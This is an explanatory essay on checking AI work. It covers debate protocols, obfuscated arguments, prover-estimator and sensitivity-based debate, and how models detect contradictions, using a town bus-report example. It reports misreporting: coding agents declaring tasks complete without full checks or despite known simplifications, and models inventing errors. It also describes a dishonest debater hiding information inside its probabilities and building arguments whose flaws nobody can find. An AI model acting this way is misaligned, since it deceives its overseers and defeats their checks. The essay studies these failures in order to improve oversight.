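In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They treat the computation as a circuit of s gates, each combining two bits into one. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and debater B points to one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate B means, then three more for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, that makes 23 bits.

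They also proved that for any problem ordinary debate can decide efficiently, the amount the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of human effort, because a judge may need to know quite a lot about depots to understand a single line about a power connection, while checking a logic gate takes no background knowledge.

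### When honest copies disagree

Cross-examination treats inconsistency as a sign of dishonesty, but honest answers vary too. In the comments on *Writeup*, one reader pointed out that a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest copies would probably answer differently. Another noted that a crude comparison would count "dog" and "canine" as a contradiction.

The rules in *Writeup* make this worse by letting the questioner ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If a copy gives the same answer 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that it will contradict itself at least once in ten attempts. A judge who took every contradiction for a lie would therefore often punish an honest debater. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, because the judge could then tell a nine-to-one split from an even one.

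In a second protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with variation by making the debater predict it. In an example from their 2023 paper, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves out one study and estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would find it clearly flawed. If the other debater objects, the judge asks many people whether it is. The model wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters, so an honest model is not penalized when people disagree, as long as it predicted how often they would.

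This protocol works well only if small changes in the individual probabilities cannot add up to a large change in the result. Suppose that shifting each probability by at most one percentage point changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most K percentage points. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K² but not with the length of the task. It can still be very large. When K is 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a practical version could probably use far fewer.

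Allowing for variation also lets a debater shade its probabilities slightly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a debater that does this while staying within the tolerance. It can win with a correct answer and still pass the judge information about something unrelated to the question. The amount is tiny in one round but can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking successive rounds for a persistent lean in one direction, which requires more work from the judge. A similar check would make sense in the bus report, where 20 estimates might all favour electric buses, each by only a small amount.

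### Flaws that neither side can locate

Cross-examination does not help against an argument whose author does not know where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. It is long and contains only a few false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that smaller numbers divide it, but nobody knew which ones. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. At least one of the two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to find the factors. Questioning copies of the dishonest debater reveals nothing, because they have no hidden knowledge to contradict and can all give the same answers.

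The honest debater can only guess where to look. If an argument divides into halves ten times, it ends in 1,024 small steps. If only one step is false, a debater who guesses at every division reaches it in one of 1,024 debates on average, and in the rest the judge sees a correct step. Honest arguments can look the same, because they can also be long and depend on every step. The dishonest debater can object to them in the same words, by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere.

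Barnes had run into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, water from both pipes had to travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could not find the flaw in an opposing argument based on the Bernoulli principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

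They describe a general strategy in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim that is easy to defend or accumulated false ones that sound reasonable.

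This greatly weakens the theoretical case for cross-examination, because the NEXP result depends on debaters who can find a flaw in an argument of any size. Barnes and Christiano argue that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, whose proofs a checker can verify in reasonable time using random choices. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring a record short enough for the honest debater to check in full.

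An adviser can face the same difficulty when nobody is dishonest. Suppose the report says that electric buses would save the town 3 million dollars a year, but the town spends only 2 million a year on its buses. Something must be wrong, yet each branch's figures look plausible and new copies keep reproducing them, so the adviser can't learn which branch to doubt by asking again. Some newer forms of debate, including prover-estimator debate and the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), get around obfuscation by rejecting arguments that a few small errors could overturn.

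## Can a final check of the assembled answer catch what the branches missed?

The adviser can learn about a branch by asking it again, but the council will act on the whole report. An integration check tests or judges the assembled answer. These checks take anywhere from seconds to days, and the quick ones catch only particular kinds of mistake.

| Check | What the checker does | What it can catch in the bus report | What it can miss |
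|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a total | Reads three costs | A plan that costs over 12 million dollars | Chargers for 14 buses in a plan that buys 12 |
| Run tests | Writes rules in advance that a program can apply | Two tables with different fleet sizes | Conflicts that no rule covers |
| Apply a rubric | Answers a fixed list of questions about the report | Chapters that assume different lifetimes for a bus | Subjects missing from the list, such as driver training |
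| Read the whole | Reads 200 pages and looks for anything wrong | Any of these | Whatever the reader overlooks |

Adding up the costs is the easiest check, but the faulty plan passes it at 11.7 million dollars. The check would be more useful if each branch also gave quantities, because the adviser would then see 14 chargers listed beside 12 buses.

A program could compare those two numbers and repeat the comparison with almost no effort whenever someone edits the report. But someone has to think of the comparison first, which is the same difficulty as in writing a convention block. A test that runs the whole plan depends less on foresight. If the adviser simulates a day's timetable with 12 buses that charge only overnight, the simulation will run short of buses by mid-afternoon, even if nobody suspected a conflict between the routes and the fleet size.

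A rubric takes more judgement, but it specifies what to look for, and models are fairly good at this kind of directed search. Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* tested whether they could find a particular figure in a long text and compare it with a claim. Claude Fable 5 was right 92% of the time and GPT-5.5 88%. At 92% accuracy, a model would still get two or three items wrong on a 30-item rubric.

### Who runs the check, and when?

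In their study of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, Li and colleagues describe several runs in which the final check mattered. In one, Kimi Code was rebuilding python-fsutil, a file-handling library. One sub-agent's code returned file permissions as a number, while another sub-agent's tests expected text, and other tests called functions with the wrong inputs. The first combined test run reported nine failures, which the main agent then had to resolve. These tests exposed the conflict because they used one sub-agent's code under another's assumptions, so they could not have exposed a wrong assumption that both had made.

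In another run, four sub-agents translated parts of bidict, a Python library. After combining the parts, the main agent compared the results and the exit codes, which indicate whether a program finished normally, but not the error messages. The check therefore covered only some of the requirements. The main agent declared the task complete even though it had identified that its version simplified some error messages and handled some inputs differently.

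Kimi Code prepared better for seqtk, the program for processing biological sequences, where 20 sub-agents had a shared interface and 22 commands to write. But the main agent assumed the sub-agents could take two hours, when the task had a 40-minute limit. It started them after 17.5 minutes and waited for the whole group. When time ran out, only two had reported back, though five others had written code, and the main agent had not reached its planned final tests. The resulting program lacked some commands and passed 92 of 440 tests. An earlier check could have shown which commands still needed work.

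Someone also has to act on the result of a check. When Kimi Code rebuilt a library called verifiers, it assigned five sub-agents to the surrounding parts and none to the central module. One sub-agent reported that it could not test the whole library because essential parts were missing. The submitted library passed none of the official tests.

In 18 of the study's 804 coordination failures, the main agent declared a task complete without fully checking it. In 17, a sub-agent assigned to check the work never returned a result, in 7, agents changed the work after the check, and in 2, nobody was responsible for putting the parts together. These 44 cases are only 5.5% of the total, but the count excludes checks like the one for seqtk, which the study classed as a timing problem.

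The adviser should therefore decide who will check the bus report and leave enough time to redo a chapter before the council meets. The check has to cover every requirement, including the timetable, and the adviser has to repeat it after any later change.

### How well do models find contradictions in long documents?

Tests and rubrics mostly cover problems that someone foresaw. To find others, the adviser could give the finished report to a model and ask it to look for contradictions. Researchers measure how well models do this by planting contradictions in documents and counting how many a model finds.

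*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026) tested models on long technical documents in which experts had inserted inconsistencies by hand. GPT-5, the best model in the test, found 64% of them. It also found inconsistencies that were already in the documents. The researchers judged 136 of its 196 suggestions on 50 scientific papers to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. A final reading by a model is therefore worth having even though it misses a lot, because people who know a document well miss things too.

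The task seems to get harder as documents get longer. In *ContraVis*, Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) planted five contradictions in each of four legal contracts. They gave GPT-4.1 the text alone, then the text with links between paragraphs that referred to each other or had similar wording.

| Length of contract | Found from the text alone | Found with linked paragraphs | Other passages flagged, text alone | Other passages flagged, with links |
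|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 47 pages | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 55 pages | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 3 |

With the links, the model found 15 of the 20 planted contradictions across all four contracts, up from 8 without them, but it also flagged 13 other passages, up from 6. Some of these may have been rules with exceptions. One of the lawyers who tried the system said it sometimes mistook those for contradictions. The test is very small, and it favours the links because the researchers had used the same kind of links to decide where to plant the contradictions.

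Larger studies also find that length matters, though the size of its effect varies. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tested 14 models on plot holes in stories, and all of them did worse on longer stories. The effect was small, with correlations between −0.1 and −0.2, but statistically significant for 13 of the models. *Logic Haystacks* (2026) asked models to find the sentences that produced a contradiction among others that looked equally relevant. Performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), the number of contradictions a model reports in a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words grows far more slowly than the story does, because the model cannot list them all. A model's short list of problems in a long report is therefore weak evidence that the report has few problems.

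Distance alone may not explain the difficulty. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that most models detected contradictions in a set of documents as well, or slightly better, when the conflicting documents were far apart. The amount of other material may matter more.

A model with too much to read can also invent problems. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers, including reversed meanings, absurd insertions and typing errors. Models found 50% of the errors when they read one paper at a time. When they read large batches, they found 2.8% and reported errors that did not exist. Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches and a program that checks every reported finding against the original text. The adviser could require the model to quote both conflicting passages, so that a program can confirm they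 are in the report before anyone investigates the conflict.

Some contradictions are even harder to catch because they involve more than two passages. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) hides 15 conflicting memos among 700. In its example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another gives her a Monday slot, and a third gives the course's teacher a Friday slot. Any two of these memos are compatible, but the three together conflict. An efficient way to find such conflicts is to read everything once, put the facts in a table, and combine them using the table.

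The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and would probably find a higher share of the contradictions. But even with those models, a check that finds none would not prove that none remain.

### What happens when nobody reads the whole?

Reading the whole report at the end requires the work that dividing the question was meant to avoid. The adviser could instead read only a summary of each branch, but the summaries may leave out the details that conflict.

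Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, measured how much this can matter using four documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence, each with four contradictions between distant sections. In the licence, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gave a Tokyo court exclusive authority over termination. Either one model reviewed the whole document, or five copies of it each reviewed a few sections and the system combined their reviews into one report.

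Nine of the ten models missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions when they read the whole document. When five copies of a model shared the reading, the same nine missed between 74% (Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning) and 100%. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, missed nearly all of them either way.

These figures are less certain because the instructions gave the copies section names that did not match the documents. Fukui corrected the names for two documents and repeated the test with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 found 87.5% of the contradictions when it read each document whole and 15% when five copies split the reading, so the mismatched names do not explain the loss.

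The combined reports seldom raised false alarms, but a report that mentioned no contradiction was still weak evidence that there was none. In the original runs, Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning missed 86.2% of the contradictions that were present, and correctly reported none in 93.8% of the cases without one. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that two chapters conflict. If the combined report mentions no conflict, that chance falls only to 0.862 / (0.862 + 0.938), or 48%.

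Better summaries might avoid some of this loss. The copies had no indication that the document had been divided, so nothing prompted them to list the clauses that might affect other sections.

### Letting a rival point to the flaw

AI debate is a way to check the whole answer without making the judge read all of it. In the 2026 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater points to a faulty step in the other's work, and the judge needs to read only 23 bits to settle a dispute over a million logic gates.

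They also proved that a judge cannot manage with much less. The value of each bit determines which of two places the judge looks at next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on *n* separate facts, the judge must be able to reach each one, so 2^ℓ must be at least *n*. With 1,000 yes-or-no facts, any of which could decide the answer, the judge must read at least 10 bits, which is still very few.

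A rival saves work only for the judge, because the rival still has to read everything to find the flaw. In practice, the rival would be a model searching a long report, and GPT-5 missed about a third of the planted inconsistencies in a similar search. But once a rival has found the order for 12 buses and the chargers for 14, even a busy councillor can confirm the mismatch in a minute.

### Can random spot checks work?

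A judge with no reliable rival could read a few pages at random, but this works badly for finding contradictions. If the conflicting figures are on two pages of a 200-page report, a judge who reads 20 random pages has about a 1% chance of seeing both.

Probabilistically checkable proofs make spot checks far more powerful. In 1992, computer scientists proved that any formal mathematical proof can be rewritten in this form, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof. If the statement is false, it rejects any purported proof at least half the time, so the chance that 10 independent checks all accept is below 0.1%.

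The rewriting works by spreading every piece of information over the whole text. A simple code, for example, takes a string of 10 bits and records whether each possible group of those bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, which produces 1,024 entries. Changing one of the original bits changes exactly half of the entries, so two strings that differ in a single place are easy to tell apart by reading a few entries at random. Practical constructions use shorter codes and add tests to check that the text is a valid encoding.

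The adviser could use this method to prove that a set of costs adds up to at most 12 million dollars, although adding them would be simpler. The method cannot prove that the depot has room for 12 buses, because no formal rules lead from a visit to the depot to that conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, makes a similar point about interactive proofs, a related family of methods. The strongest results for interactive proofs depend on looking inside the computation being checked, so applying them to a human judge would require reading the "code" behind that person's judgement.

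### Estimating where a mistake might be

A rival cannot point to a flaw that nobody can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with such arguments by giving the rival an easier job. A prover makes the argument, and an estimator only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In outline, the debate works like this:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
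2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide that subclaim in the same way. The prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities differ from the earlier one in the direction the prover named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
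5. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the last reward depends on that judgement.

Suppose the prover claims that electric buses would save the town 3 million dollars a year, when the town spends only 2 million on buses. The prover supports this with ten subclaims. One of them must be false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same with the next ten subclaims, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

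This protection puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator can still claim that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Under that estimate, the conclusion is certain to fail, although the probability for each separate subclaim is only 10 points off. The honest prover has no large error to point to, and the true argument looks just like the obfuscated one.

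The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if they can find a stable way to divide the question, meaning that small changes in the branch answers do not flip the answer at the root. More exactly, a division is ρ-stable if, whenever each branch answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(the root answer is wrong) ≤ ρε

however the errors happen to fall together. Suppose a conclusion needs 99 subclaims to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being false. If no two are ever false at the same time, the conclusion is wrong 99% of the time. But if the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do, it takes 17 errors to overturn it. With the same 1% error rate, the conclusion is wrong at most about 4% of the time.

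The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might use the protocol to argue that an AI research agent is safe. They argue that instability does not lead to false answers, because the protocol gives no answer where stability fails, but they acknowledge that the protocol would be of little use if stability failed for many relevant questions.

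The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol can still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The proof allows the estimator's computation to grow with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step, which is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

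### How many branches could change the answer?

Li and colleagues made the stability requirement a rule of the debate. Alice divides the question and answers each part. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise he picks one part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters, and they repeat the process on that part until they reach one that a person can judge.

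Their measure is called fractional block sensitivity. A group of subclaims is critical if changing all the answers in the group would change the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight, and the weights in each critical group must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Using weights that add up to ρ, Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

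If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a critical group, because correcting them would change the conclusion. That group has a weight of at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer.

| Conclusion | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that one random pick finds an error in a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims are true | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |
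| Most of 99 studies agree, and Alice claims 50 do | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| Most of 99 studies agree, and Alice claims 66 do | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |

If the debate goes through *d* levels, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose a false answer. A complete three-level tree with 99 branches at each level would have about 970,000 endpoints. Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for judgements can do substantially better.

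This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee applies to each question and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. It still needs a division with low sensitivity, which whole-task requirements often prevent.

If 20 branches must all assume 12 buses, any one branch that plans for 14 breaks the requirement, so the sensitivity is 20. If each branch must also follow 10 shared conventions, the sensitivity rises to 200, and checking one randomly chosen convention in one randomly chosen branch has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a lone violation. Grouping the conventions by branch does not help, because the sensitivities at the two levels, 20 and 10, still multiply to 200.

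A budget's sensitivity to wrong estimates depends on how much room it leaves. Suppose a plan has 20 items estimated at half a million dollars each, for a total of 10 million, and any item with a wrong estimate costs twice as much. If the limit is 10 million, one wrong estimate breaks the budget and the sensitivity is 20. Raising the limit to 12 million lowers the sensitivity to 4, because it then takes five wrong estimates to break the budget.

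The town's consistent plan costs 11.5 million dollars against a limit of 12 million, so an overrun of 6% on the buses, 27% on the depot or 42% on the chargers would push it over the limit. A careful adviser would therefore have to check all three branches, which the debate was supposed to avoid.

Some of these requirements do not need a debate. A program can compare 200 conventions instantly if the branches state them in a fixed format. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols could similarly use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. The adviser would then need to debate only the cost estimates.

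The adviser can also reduce the number of estimates that matter. If suppliers agree to fixed prices for the chargers and for work on the depot, only the cost of the buses can still push the total over budget. The answer then depends entirely on one branch, but its sensitivity is only 1 because the adviser knows which branch to check.
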